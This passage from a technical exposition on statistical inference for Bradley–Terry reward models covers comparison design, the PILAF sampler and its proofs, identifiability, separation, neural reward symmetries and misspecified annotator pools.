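The comparisons with g = 3 supply two thirds of the information, even though an annotator choosing between two responses whose rewards differ by 3 will almost always choose the better one. If θ were 0.8 instead of 1, the better response would lose 8.3 per cent of the time instead of 4.7 per cent, and a few hundred comparisons can detect this near-doubling. With g = 1, the same change in θ raises the losing rate only from 27 to 31 per cent.

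### Which comparisons are informative

The table gives the information for other values of g, again with θ* = 1, and the standard error if all 400 comparisons had that value of g.

| g | Win probability | σ′(θ*g) | Information g²σ′(θ*g) | Standard error, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.113 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.439 | 0.075 |
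| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.407 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.166 | 0.123 |

With u = θ*g, the peak is at the maximum of u²σ′(u). Setting the derivative to zero gives u tanh(u/2) = 2, whose positive solution is u ≈ 2.4, where σ(u) ≈ 0.92. Beyond that point, a larger g no longer makes up for the rarity of upsets.

Feng and colleagues recommend asking annotators about pairs with a large label variance, which means similar rewards, and a large gradient difference g. The first recommendation is a version of the common advice to ask about near-ties, and it is right when g is held fixed, because σ′ peaks at a reward gap of zero. With a single parameter, however, the gap is θ*g, so pairs with similar rewards are exactly the pairs with a small g, and the two recommendations conflict.

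With several parameters, a pair of responses can have equal rewards but very different features. Suppose θ* = (1, 1) and g = (3, −3), so that one response has much more of the first feature and the other much more of the second. The reward gap is zero, and the comparison is highly informative about whether annotators value one feature more than the other. It carries no information about the scale of the reward, because doubling both parameters leaves the gap at zero. The information about scale is (Δ*)²σ′(Δ*), which peaks at a gap of 2.4. A developer who collected only pairs with equal rewards could therefore learn the relative value of the features but not the scale of the reward.

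Choosing pairs to make estimates precise is a problem of optimal experimental design. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of A. In large samples the confidence region for θ is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det(A), so a D-optimal design minimises that volume. With one parameter, this means maximising g²σ′(θ*g). If every pair is an exact tie, the determinant is zero.

A depends on θ*, which the developer does not know before collecting the data. Linear regression with constant noise avoids this problem because the information is E[g gᵀ] whatever θ* is. With preference data, the developer can treat σ′ as a constant and design the comparisons for E[g gᵀ], which loses little efficiency if the gaps are small. The developer can also estimate θ from a first batch and design the next batch around that estimate, but later comparisons then depend on earlier answers.

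*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* computes the design in advance. It generalises the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to ranked lists. For linear models, the theorem states that a D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction variance over the candidates, a property called G-optimality. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses a G-optimal design for preferences to build a DPO sampler, also computed before training, with a guarantee of convergence in two rounds. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, conclude that a good dataset should explore the space of representations while comparing pairs with "moderate reward differences". This conclusion fits the calculation above better than the advice to seek near-ties does.

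### What PILAF samples, and why

Feng and colleagues designed PILAF to make the reward loss push the policy in the direction that increases its penalised value J, which is a different purpose from that of a D-optimal design. The theoretical version, T-PILAF, starts from the current policy π_θ and its DPO reward r_θ. It defines an optimistic variant π⁺, proportional to π_θ exp(r_θ), and a pessimistic variant π⁻, proportional to π_θ exp(−r_θ), with normalising constants Z⁺(x) and Z⁻(x). With probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), the pair consists of one response from each variant. Otherwise, both responses come from π_θ.

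If we ignore the order of the two responses, the probability of a pair is

π_θ(y₁ | x) π_θ(y₂ | x) / [2(1 + Z⁺Z⁻) σ′(Δ_θ)].

Compared with drawing both responses from π_θ, T-PILAF favours pairs with a large fitted gap over near-ties. For the same prompt, it multiplies the probability of a pair with a gap of 3 by a factor 5.5 times as large as the factor for a tie.

The division by σ′ serves to make a curve straight. The gradient of the population loss at θ contains the difference between true and fitted win probabilities, σ(Δ_true) − σ(Δ_θ), while the gradient of J contains the difference between the gaps themselves, Δ_true − Δ_θ. For small errors, the difference in probabilities is about σ′(Δ_θ) times the difference in gaps, so dividing by σ′ turns one into the other. The weight w(x) = (1 + Z⁺Z⁻)/Z̄, where Z̄ is the average of 1 + Z⁺Z⁻ over prompts, cancels the factor that varies from prompt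 to prompt. Theorem 4.1 states the result:

∇L(θ) = −(β/Z̄) ∇J(π_θ) + T₂.

Gradient descent on the loss therefore amounts to gradient ascent on J, apart from the error T₂. Feng and colleagues bound T₂ by the average squared error in the gaps times 0.1(1 + e^(2R))G/Z̄, where R bounds the rewards and G bounds their gradients. They call T₂ a minor second-order error. It is minor once the fitted gaps are close to the true ones, but the bound grows exponentially with R. At R = 5, the factor 0.1(1 + e^(2R)) exceeds 2,200.

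Theorem 4.1 concerns the population risk L, so it gives the average direction of a gradient step over all the comparisons the scheme might produce. At θ* both gradients are zero, and the theorem doesn't determine how far sampling error moves θ̂ from θ* in a finite dataset. Near the target the population gradient is about A(θ − θ*). In the 400-comparison example, its size is 0.027 at one standard error from θ*, and the standard deviation of the empirical gradient around it is √(0.302/400), also 0.027. Within one standard error of the target, the noise in the gradient is therefore at least as large as the population gradient, whose direction the theorem aligns with J.

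### A change of policy in the proof

Sampling error is the subject of Theorem 4.2. It applies the normal limit above to T-PILAF and bounds Ω by a constant times the inverse of

Σ* = E[Cov_{y∼π*}(∇r*(x, y) | x)],

the average covariance of reward gradients among the responses of the optimal policy π*. The choice of π* matters because, as Feng and colleagues also show, this matrix is proportional to the curvature of J at its maximum. The estimate would then be most precise in the directions that matter most for the policy's value.

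The proof first assumes that the label variance under the fitted reward is at most C times the variance under the true reward. The 1/σ′ in the sampling density then cancels the σ′ in the Hessian up to a factor of C, leaving the covariance of ∇r* among responses from π_θ, the policy that produced the data. The next line of the February 2025 version takes the covariance under π* instead, without justifying the change.

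The substitution can make a large difference. Suppose ∇r* is 1 for one kind of response and 0 for all others, and π_θ produces that kind 1 per cent of the time while π* produces it half of the time. The variance is 0.0099 under π_θ and 0.25 under π*, so the information in the restated bound is about 25 times what the proof establishes. A modest error in the reward can cause this discrepancy. A policy's log-odds shift by the change in reward divided by β, so at β = 0.1, the value in the PILAF experiments, an error of 0.46 in the reward gap is enough. The assumption about label variances then holds with C = 1.6, so it does not rule out the discrepancy.

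A lower bound on the ratio of the policies would repair the step. If π_θ(y | x) is at least κ times π*(y | x) for every response, the covariance under π_θ is at least κ times the covariance under π*, and the theorem holds with an extra factor 1/κ. Bounded rewards imply such a κ, but it can be as small as exp(−2R/β), which is about two in a billion for R = 1 and β = 0.1. Even without this factor, the constant that Feng and colleagues call universal depends on C and on the largest value of 1 + Z⁺Z⁻. The theorem is most informative when the sampling policy is already close to optimal. The normal limit is unaffected, because the general result for an arbitrary sampling distribution does not use this step. Feng and colleagues published the paper in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the abstract, they again claim optimality from "both an optimization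 and a statistical perspective".

### The practical scheme and its experiments

Z⁺ and Z⁻ are sums over all possible responses, so the practical version of PILAF replaces them with 1. Half of the pairs then come from π_θ alone and half from the two variants. The practical version also builds π⁺ and π⁻ one token at a time, by mixing the logits (the scores a language model assigns to each possible next token) of the current model h_θ and the reference model h_ref. The optimistic variant π⁺ uses (1 + β)h_θ − βh_ref, and the pessimistic variant π⁻ uses (1 − β)h_θ + βh_ref. Setting Z⁺ = Z⁻ = 1 also makes every weight w(x) equal to 1, so the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. A pair requires three forward passes on average instead of two, and the annotation cost does not change.

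Feng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, with prompts from the HH-RLHF dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a second reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, instead of annotators to produce labels under the Bradley–Terry assumption. They compared PILAF with ordinary sampling from the current policy, a best-of-8 method that pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses, and a hybrid that takes one response from the current policy and one from a reference policy. The scores are values of J on the test prompts, where higher is better.

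| Setting | PILAF | Ordinary | Best-of-8 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels once per iteration | −12.30 | −13.68 | −13.37 | −12.80 |
| New labels at every step | −6.42 | −7.11 | −6.77 | −8.96 |
| Every step, from an overfitted policy | −6.19 | −7.93 | −7.28 | −7.82 |

PILAF has the best score in all three settings. In the first, it matched the final rewards of the other methods about halfway through training. In the second, its average reward is close to that of ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96), and most of its advantage comes from staying closer to the reference model. The tables give one score per method and no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of each difference would appear again in another run.

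These experiments test policies and do not test asymptotic normality. A test of normality would draw many independent sets of comparisons from the same design, fit the parameters to each, and compare the spread of the estimates with Ω. One large training run per method is not enough for this. The simulated annotators also follow the Bradley–Terry model by construction, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when people deviate from that model.

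### Sampling noise and optimisation noise

Of the several quantities called "the gradient" during training, only the empirical gradient at θ* determines the standard error. It is random because the dataset is random, and only more labels reduce this noise. In the 400-comparison example, it has mean zero and standard deviation 0.027. If it is +0.027, the minimum of the empirical risk lies about 0.027/0.302 = 0.09 below the target.

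The gradient over the same 400 comparisons is zero at θ̂, because θ̂ minimises the loss on them. The size of the gradient where the optimiser stops measures how well it has converged, but a value near zero is no evidence that θ̂ is near θ*.

Instead of either of these, training software usually uses gradients on minibatches, which are small random subsets of the comparisons. Liu and colleagues describe this standard practice, called stochastic gradient training. At θ̂, the gradient on a minibatch of 20 has a standard deviation of about 0.12, even though the gradient on the full dataset is zero. This variation is optimisation noise, which a developer can remove with more computation and no new labels. The scatter of minibatch gradients helps to estimate B, but only if it is scaled by the size of the minibatch and the comparisons are independent.

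Common training habits can leave a gradient too large for premise 5, which allows only one of smaller order than n^(−1/2).

**Weight decay** adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the risk. The minimum then satisfies ∇L_n(θ) = −λθ, so the gradient of L_n does not vanish there, however long training lasts. In the example, λ = 0.01 shifts the estimate about 0.03 towards zero. With 400 comparisons this shift is a third of a standard error, and a nominal 95 per cent interval still covers θ* about 94 per cent of the time. With 40,000 comparisons the standard error falls to 0.009 but the shift does not, and fewer than one interval in ten covers θ*. The estimate is still approximately normal, but around the minimiser of the penalised population risk. To keep θ* as the target, λ must shrink faster than 1/√n.

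**Early stopping.** Each step of gradient descent with step size η removes a fraction ηa of the remaining error in a direction with curvature a. If two directions have curvatures 0.3 and 0.003, the step size is 0.1, and the error starts at 1 in each, then after 1,000 steps the error is negligible in the steep direction but still 0.74 in the flat one. The gradient in the flat direction is only 0.002, so the loss curve looks flat. With 10,000 comparisons and A = B, the standard error in that direction is 0.18, so the estimate is still four standard errors from the minimum, on the side where it started.

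Under stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size η, the parameters keep moving around θ̂ indefinitely, with a variance of about η/2 if A = B and each step uses one comparison. In the 400-comparison example, a step size of 0.01 gives this movement a standard deviation of 0.07, which is nearly as large as the sampling error. A nominal 95 per cent interval that leaves out this movement covers θ* about 88 per cent of the time.

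Averaging solves this last problem. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that if the step size decreases more slowly than 1/t, the average of all the parameter vectors visited has the same normal limit as the exact minimiser, with variance A⁻¹BA⁻¹. Their method uses each independent observation only once, so a single pass over the data does not in itself rule out a valid standard error. The average satisfies premise 5 even though it does not exactly minimise the empirical risk. But the proof holds only if the risk leads the iterates to a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Logistic regression on fixed features can meet this condition, but a fully trainable network generally does not.

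PILAF's experiments are fairly typical of ordinary practice. Feng and colleagues train every parameter for two passes over the data with Adam, a stochastic gradient method that adapts the step size for each parameter, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Their theorem assumes that √n times the remaining gradient vanishes, which this procedure does not guarantee. More training steps would reduce the gradient in directions where the loss has some curvature, but in directions with no curvature the gradient from the comparisons is zero however long training lasts.

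## Whether the comparisons identify the reward parameters

Moving θ in some directions changes none of the reward gaps that annotators judge, so the population risk has no curvature in those directions. Comparisons identify a quantity if any two parameter vectors that give it different values also give different probabilities for some choice under the comparison design. If the comparisons do not identify θ, the population risk has more than one minimiser, contrary to premise 1, and its Hessian is usually singular, contrary to premise 4. More comparisons from the same design do not fix either failure.

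### Shifts within a prompt

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so adding any function b(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood of every possible dataset unchanged. Annotators' choices can show that one answer to a tax question has a reward 2 higher than another, but not whether both answers are good or whether answers about tax deserve higher rewards than answers about cooking.

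For a direction v in parameter space,

vᵀAv = E[σ′(Δ*)(vᵀg)²].

Since σ′ is always positive, this is zero exactly when vᵀg = 0 for essentially every comparison in the design. A feature such as prompt length has the same value for both responses, so its entry in g is always zero and its weight can be anything. The same is true of a constant added by the scalar head. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should either impose a normalisation or interpret a reward model only through the comparisons it implies.

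Sometimes the form of the reward hides the problem. If the reward is θ times the length of the response, A is invertible, and the reward of a single response has a standard error. But this form sets the reward of an empty response to zero, and no comparison can test that choice.

A shift b(x) is harmless in the later training stage because it also cancels from the best policy, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. The shift matters when a developer compares rewards across prompts, for example by discarding every response that scores below a fixed threshold. DPO determines the shift because its reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), makes the average of exp(r/β) over responses from π_ref equal 1 for every prompt.

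*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes that annotators also compare responses to different prompts. It argues that they should make fewer mistakes because rewards differ more between prompts than within one. Such comparisons would also link the reward levels of different prompts, leaving only one unknown constant for the whole reward function. This assumes that people can consistently judge whether an answer about taxes is better than a recipe.

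### Three responses and three constraints

Suppose three responses to one prompt each have their own score, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and the true scores are equal. Annotators make 400 comparisons between responses 1 and 2, and 25 between responses 2 and 3. Each comparison has Fisher information 0.25 because the scores are equal, so the variance of the estimated difference is 1/(400 × 0.25) = 0.01 for the first pair and 1/(25 × 0.25) = 0.16 for the second. The two estimates are independent, so the estimated difference between u₁ and u₃ has variance 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17.

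The single scores have no variance until someone fixes their level. A reference constraint sets one score to zero, and a sum constraint makes the scores add up to zero. The standard errors are:

| Quantity | u₁ = 0 | u₃ = 0 | Sum = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| u₂ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| u₃ | 0.41 | 0 | 0.27 |
| u₁ − u₂ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| u₂ − u₃ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| u₁ − u₃ | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

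With the same data, the standard error of u₁ can be 0, 0.15 or 0.41 depending on the normalization, while the standard errors of the differences stay the same. With u₃ as the reference, treating the estimates of u₁ and u₂ as independent gives their difference a standard error of 0.57 instead of 0.10. The two estimates share the error in response 3, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

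*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) reports the same effect in a survey of favourite online activities. Respondents made 750 comparisons among 21 activities, and the software took the first activity in the file, "Virtual Meeting", as the reference. That activity had appeared in only eight comparisons, so all the others received very wide intervals. Under the sum constraint, "Virtual Meeting" had the wide interval and most of the others were narrow. Wu and colleagues recommend the sum constraint because, as they prove, it minimises the total variance of the scores.

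The constraint must fix the level of the scores. Requiring u₁ = u₂ does not, because the equality still holds after adding a constant to all three. It also forces the first two responses to have equal scores, which the data may contradict.

A generalised inverse gives the same answers without rewriting the model. The Hessian for the three scores has no ordinary inverse, because it maps the vector (1, 1, 1) to zero. Its pseudoinverse inverts it in the directions with curvature and is zero in the others. Wu and colleagues show that this pseudoinverse is the limiting covariance under the sum constraint. Each of the other constraints corresponds to a different generalised inverse, but all of these inverses give the same variance for any difference between scores.

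Tables of results often report only one standard error per item. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes *quasi standard errors*, which are chosen so that the squares for any two items add up to roughly the variance of their difference, whichever item is the reference. In our example they are 0.1, 0 and 0.4, and they reproduce the variances of all three differences exactly. With more items, the match is usually approximate. In the comparison of universities in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), quasi standard errors of 0.030 and 0.031 give a standard error of 0.043 for the difference between St. Gallen and Milan.

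A ridge penalty (weight decay) also selects one solution. The likelihood does not depend on the common level of the scores, so the penalty alone determines it and makes the scores sum to zero. But the inverse of the penalised Hessian is misleading as a variance estimate for individual scores. If we add 0.05(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²) to the total loss over the 425 comparisons, this inverse gives each score a standard error of about 1.8. Nearly all of that comes from the weak penalty and would change with the penalty's strength. The sandwich formula, with the inverse of the penalised Hessian as its outer factors, assigns no variance to the common level and nearly reproduces the last column of the table.

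### The scale of the reward and the noise of the annotators

Suppose choices follow σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/s), where s measures how noisy the annotators are. Multiplying r and s by the same positive number does not change the choice probabilities. For example, a winning probability of 88 per cent could come from a reward gap of 2 with s = 1 or a gap of 1 with s = 0.5. Li and Xu (2026) therefore treat s as fixed in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*. The logistic loss sets s = 1, so reward is measured in units of annotator noise.

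If a developer switches to annotators who have the same values but are half as noisy, all the fitted reward gaps double. In the later training stage, this has the same effect as halving the penalty β, so the policy moves further from the reference model. The unknown scale can therefore change the policy, whereas an unknown constant added to every reward for the same prompt cannot. Giving each annotator a separate noise level still doesn't identify the common scale.

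### Estimating disagreement as well as reward

People might agree that one response is mediocre and split over whether another is brilliant or terrible. A single reward cannot express this difference. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which the value of a response to a randomly chosen annotator is normal with mean r and standard deviation s, both depending on the prompt and the response. The first response wins with probability

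Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Adding a constant to all means changes nothing, and neither does multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number. An 84 per cent preference fits a gap of 1 with standard deviations of 0.71, or a gap of 3 with standard deviations of 2.12.

Their solution is to collect two extra labels for single responses. Each label records whether the value of the response exceeds a threshold, τ₁ or τ₂, with τ₁ < τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding normal quantiles, then

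s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose 84 per cent of annotators place a response above a threshold of −1 and 31 per cent place it above a threshold of 1. Then z₁ ≈ 1 and z₂ ≈ −0.5, so s ≈ 1.33 and r ≈ 0.33. One threshold would not be enough, because stretching all values away from it by a common factor preserves both the probability of exceeding it and every comparison.

The proof requires q₁ and q₂ to describe the same human judgments as the comparisons. In the experiments, however, Fang and colleagues obtain the labels by thresholding scores from another reward model or from a language model used as a judge. A reward model's score for a given response is fixed, so the probability of exceeding a threshold is 0 or 1 and the corresponding quantile is infinite. The trained network still gives a finite s because it pools similar responses. But s then partly measures how badly the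 network predicts the other model's score, which isn't the same as disagreement among people.

The anchored models predict preferences better than the baselines in most of the tests. Trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset with several human labels per comparison, the anchored model with labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked 83.8 per cent of pairs correctly on the benchmark RewardBench. The Bradley–Terry model ranked 79.4 per cent correctly, and the normal model without anchors 78.7 per cent. None of the baselines received information from the judge, so the gain may come from the extra supervision rather than from identification. Fang and colleagues also report a simulation in which the anchored model recovers both the mean and the variance, which is more direct evidence for the theory.

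They also prove a rate of convergence, n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of comparisons or anchor labels, whichever is smaller, α is the smoothness of the two functions, and d is the number of features. With α = 2 and the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, a million times more data would reduce this bound by less than 1 per cent. The result doesn't provide a limiting distribution, so it gives no standard errors.

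### Connected comparisons

If annotators had never compared response 3 with either of the others, its score could take any value, and no single constraint would identify all the scores. The comparisons form a graph with a point for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model*, a constraint that fixes the common level identifies the scores as long as this graph is connected.

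If every response has its own score, preference data for reward models contain far too few comparisons to identify the scores. Sun and colleagues note that annotators typically compare each response only once, so N responses give N/2 comparisons and the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs. They contrast this with a public leaderboard where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model.

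Reward models link comparisons through shared features. Li and Xu give an example with four options described by two features: (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing the first two options reveals the sum of the two weights, and comparing the last two reveals their difference. Together these determine both weights, although the pairs have no option in common. For a linear reward, the feature differences g must span the whole parameter space. Relying on shared features assumes that a feature has the same value to annotators wherever it occurs.

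### When the estimate is infinite

A finite sample may have no finite estimate even if the population risk has a unique minimiser. For example, if θ* = 1 and there are ten independent comparisons with g = 3, the better response wins each with probability σ(3) = 0.953, and all ten with probability 0.953¹⁰, or about 0.62. When it wins all ten, the average loss is log(1 + e^(−3θ)), which keeps falling as θ grows, so no finite θ minimises it.

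In 1957, Ford found the necessary and sufficient condition for item scores to have a unique finite estimate. As Wu and colleagues state it, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. This condition can fail even when the comparison graph is connected. If response 3 in our example had lost all 25 of its comparisons, its estimated score would be minus infinity.

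Albert and Anderson treated the general case of logistic regression in 1984. The data are *separated* if θ can move in some direction that makes at least one observed choice more probable and none less probable. The estimate then diverges in that direction. If the data are not separated and the differences g span the parameter space, a unique finite estimate exists. Li and Xu emphasise that a positive definite information matrix does not rule out separation, because the matrix describes the design, while separation depends on the labels annotators happened to give.

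In the example, the probability of separation is 0.62 for ten comparisons, 0.008 for 100 and about 4 in a billion for 400. Events whose probability goes to zero don't affect convergence in distribution, so the normal limit holds. But separation has positive probability for every n, so the maximum likelihood estimate never has a finite mean or variance. A⁻¹/n is the variance of the normal approximation to its distribution, not of the estimate itself.

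The total sample size can be a poor guide to the risk of separation. If only ten of 10,000 comparisons involve a rare feature, those ten labels may all favor it or all disfavor it, and its estimated weight is then infinite. Separation is certain if there are at least as many parameters as comparisons and the differences g are linearly independent. For any set of labels, some θ then fits all of them, and scaling it up improves the fit.

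Software still returns an estimate because training stops at some point. Suppose it stops at θ = 5 after ten wins out of ten. The inverse Hessian gives a standard error of about 190, which at least shows that the estimate is unreliable. The sandwich formula gives 0.105 because the residuals in B̂ shrink as fast as the curvature in Â, and the two effects cancel. The resulting interval, 4.8 to 5.2, looks very precise but is far from the true value of 1.

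A penalty makes the estimate finite, but the strength of the penalty then largely determines the estimate's size. With a ridge penalty (λ/2)θ² added to the average loss, the estimate is about 1.1 for λ = 0.1, 1.7 for λ = 0.01 and 2.4 for λ = 0.001. Firth's correction avoids the need to choose λ by subtracting half the log-determinant of the total Hessian from the total loss. With one parameter and a constant g, this is the same as adding half a win and half a loss to the data. The estimated winning probability becomes 10.5/11, which gives θ̂ = log(21)/3 ≈ 1.01, almost equal to θ* by luck. Li and Xu note that the corrected loss is generally not convex and that a finite estimate does not prove the data were informative.

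Ten wins out of ten would occur with probability below 5 per cent if θ were less than 0.35, so 0.35 is a valid lower 95 per cent confidence bound on θ, but the data give no upper bound.

### Neural rewards

In a neural network, different weights can produce the same reward function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the reward, so a layer with 100 units has 100! equivalent arrangements. These are usually separate points, and the risk can still curve upwards around each one. Other symmetries are continuous. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so we can multiply its incoming weights (including any bias) by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without affecting the reward. The target is then a curve or surface, and the Hessian is singular everywhere on it.

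A reward with two weights, r = abφ, is enough to show this. Suppose the true coefficient of φ is 1. Every point on the curve ab = 1 minimises the population risk. At a = b = 1 the Hessian is

E[σ′(Δ*)g²] × [[1, 1], [1, 1]],

where g is the difference in φ. It is zero along the direction (1, −1), so there is no limiting normal distribution for a and b separately. The product ab is still approximately normal, since it is just the coefficient in a logistic regression. We could require a = b > 0 or use a generalised inverse, as with the three scores.

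This fix fails if the amount of redundancy changes from point to point on the target. Suppose r = a tanh(bφ) and annotators are indifferent between all responses. Then either a = 0 and b is arbitrary, or b = 0 and a is arbitrary, and the Hessian is zero where the two lines cross, at a = b = 0. The fitted b is the value that best matches the noise, so it stays random however large the sample, and even the fitted reward need not be approximately normal. The same problem arises in any network with more hidden units than the true reward requires.

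Convergence of the reward function is a weaker requirement than convergence of its parameters. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a standard feedforward network on fixed embeddings, fitted reward gaps approach the true ones over most of the embedding space. They assume a smooth true reward and a training loss close to the global minimum. They describe the reward as recovered up to an additive constant, but if annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant. The theorem gives an error rate but no limiting distribution.

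Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models of this kind. It replaces the Hessian with a measure of how much of the parameter space fits almost as well as the best parameters. Let V(ε) be the prior probability that the excess population risk is below ε. In a regular model with d parameters, V(ε) shrinks like ε^(d/2) because the well-fitting parameters form a small ellipsoid. In a singular model, it shrinks like ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where λ is the *learning coefficient* and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Around the curve ab = 1, the well-fitting parameters form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, compared with λ = 1 for a regular model with two parameters.

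For a Bayesian analysis, the negative logarithm of the probability of the data, averaged over the prior, is approximately

nL_n(θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

With n = 10,000, the complexity penalty is 4.6 for the curve and 9.2 for a regular model with two parameters. If the preference model is correct, predictions averaged over the posterior distribution have an expected excess risk of about λ/n, compared with d/(2n) for a regular model with d parameters. A large network can therefore predict well despite having far more parameters than comparisons, if its λ is small.

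The basic theory assumes a bounded parameter set and an analytic risk, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point. It describes averages over a posterior distribution, while ordinary training returns a single parameter vector after a limited number of steps. Large networks have no known formula for λ, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameters near the trained weights. Even a known λ would not provide a covariance matrix for θ̂ or a standard error for a reward, so for neural rewards, researchers have to build intervals directly for the reward differences.

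## What is estimated when the preference model is wrong

If the comparison design identifies θ, the population risk has a single minimiser, but this minimiser may not describe any annotator. Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response of a given pair. The Bradley–Terry model is correct if some θ makes σ(Δ_θ) equal to q for every pair. It is wrong if annotators want different things, or if their choices depend on reward gaps through a function other than σ.

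For a given pair, the expected loss is

H(q) + KL(q ‖ σ(Δ_θ)), where KL(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The first term, H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), is the loss that remains even if the model predicts q exactly, and it does not depend on θ. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, which is zero only if the probabilities agree. The target θ* therefore minimises the average divergence over the pairs in the design. Statisticians call θ* the *pseudo-true parameter*, or the Kullback–Leibler projection of the true probabilities onto the model.

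The estimate still converges to this target, as White showed for maximum likelihood in general. For a linear reward it is enough that the feature differences g span the parameter space and that annotators never choose with certainty, because the population risk then has a single finite minimum and is strictly convex. Setting its gradient to zero gives

E[(σ(Δ*) − q) g] = 0.

The bracket is zero for every pair if the preference model is correct, but only on average if the model is wrong, with errors on some pairs cancelling errors on others. A zero average is enough for √n(θ̂ − θ*) to have a normal limit, with the full sandwich as its variance. For a neural reward, however, an invertible E[σ′(Δ*) g gᵀ] no longer guarantees that A is invertible, because the Hessian still contains the reward's second derivatives.

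The cancellation depends on how often annotators see each pair. If the model is wrong, a developer can therefore change the target by showing the same annotators different pairs.

### One population, several targets

Take a reward with one parameter. Half of the annotators have θ = 0.5, the other half have θ = 3.5, and each of them follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The average annotator has θ = 2. Every comparison comes from a new annotator, and the fit pools all the labels. If all pairs have g = 1, the first response wins with probability (σ(0.5) + σ(3.5))/2 = 0.797, and the target is the θ that solves σ(θ) = 0.797, which is 1.365. Other designs give other targets:

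| Pairs shown | First response wins | Target θ* |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.1 | 55.0% | 1.99 |
| g = 1 | 79.7% | 1.365 |
| g = 3 | 90.9% | 0.766 |
| g = 10 | 99.7% | 0.57 |
| half g = 1, half g = 3 | 85.3% | 0.90 |

The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so for small gaps the average win probability reflects the average θ. For large gaps, the annotators with θ = 3.5 already choose the first response almost every time, so widening the gap barely changes their choices. Nearly all choices of the second response then come from the other half of the annotators, and the target falls towards 0.5.

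Suppose two developers collect 10,000 comparisons each, one with g = 1 and the other with g = 3. They will report intervals of about 1.37 ± 0.05 and 0.77 ± 0.02. Each interval has correct coverage for its own target, and neither developer can detect a problem, because with a single value of g the model fits the win rate perfectly. But the two rewards lead to different policies, since using the second instead of the first has the same effect as raising the penalty β by 78 per cent.

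The mixed design does reveal the misfit. At θ* = 0.90, the model underestimates the win probability by 8.5 percentage points for g = 1 and overestimates it by 2.8 points for g = 3. These errors cancel in the gradient because pairs with g = 3 have three times the weight of pairs with g = 1.

The design can even change which response appears better. If 60 per cent of annotators have θ = −0.5 and 40 per cent have θ = 3, the average is 0.9. With g = 1 the target is 0.44, so the feature counts in a response's favour. With g = 5 the first response wins only 44.6 per cent of the time and the target is −0.04, so the feature counts slightly against it. The sign changes because the win rate reflects how strongly annotators feel when the gap is narrow, but depends mostly on how many favour each response when the gap is wide.

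### Preferences that form a cycle

In these examples each annotator group has its own reward, but no single reward fits the pooled choices. Pooling can also produce a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Each annotator is consistent, but in the pooled choices response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each two thirds of the time.

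Suppose response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each in two-thirds of comparisons, and the model gives each response its own score. If the design shows the three pairs equally often, the target scores are all equal, and the model predicts a 50 per cent chance of winning for each response in every pair. If the design leaves out the comparison between 3 and 1, the target puts response 1 above response 2 by log 2, or 0.69, and response 2 above response 3 by the same amount. These scores imply that 1 beats 3 in 80 per cent of comparisons, but the true figure is 33 per cent. The developer can put any of the three responses on top by choosing which pair to leave out. The model fits the remaining two pairs perfectly each time, so the cycle can't be detected from the data.

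### Pooled annotators and the Borda count

If each response has its own score and the design draws both responses of a pair independently from one distribution D, the target ranks responses by how often they beat a random draw from D. This is because the zero-gradient condition makes each response's average fitted win probability against opponents drawn from D equal to its true average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity back to Zermelo. The fitted average is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher score also has a higher true average.

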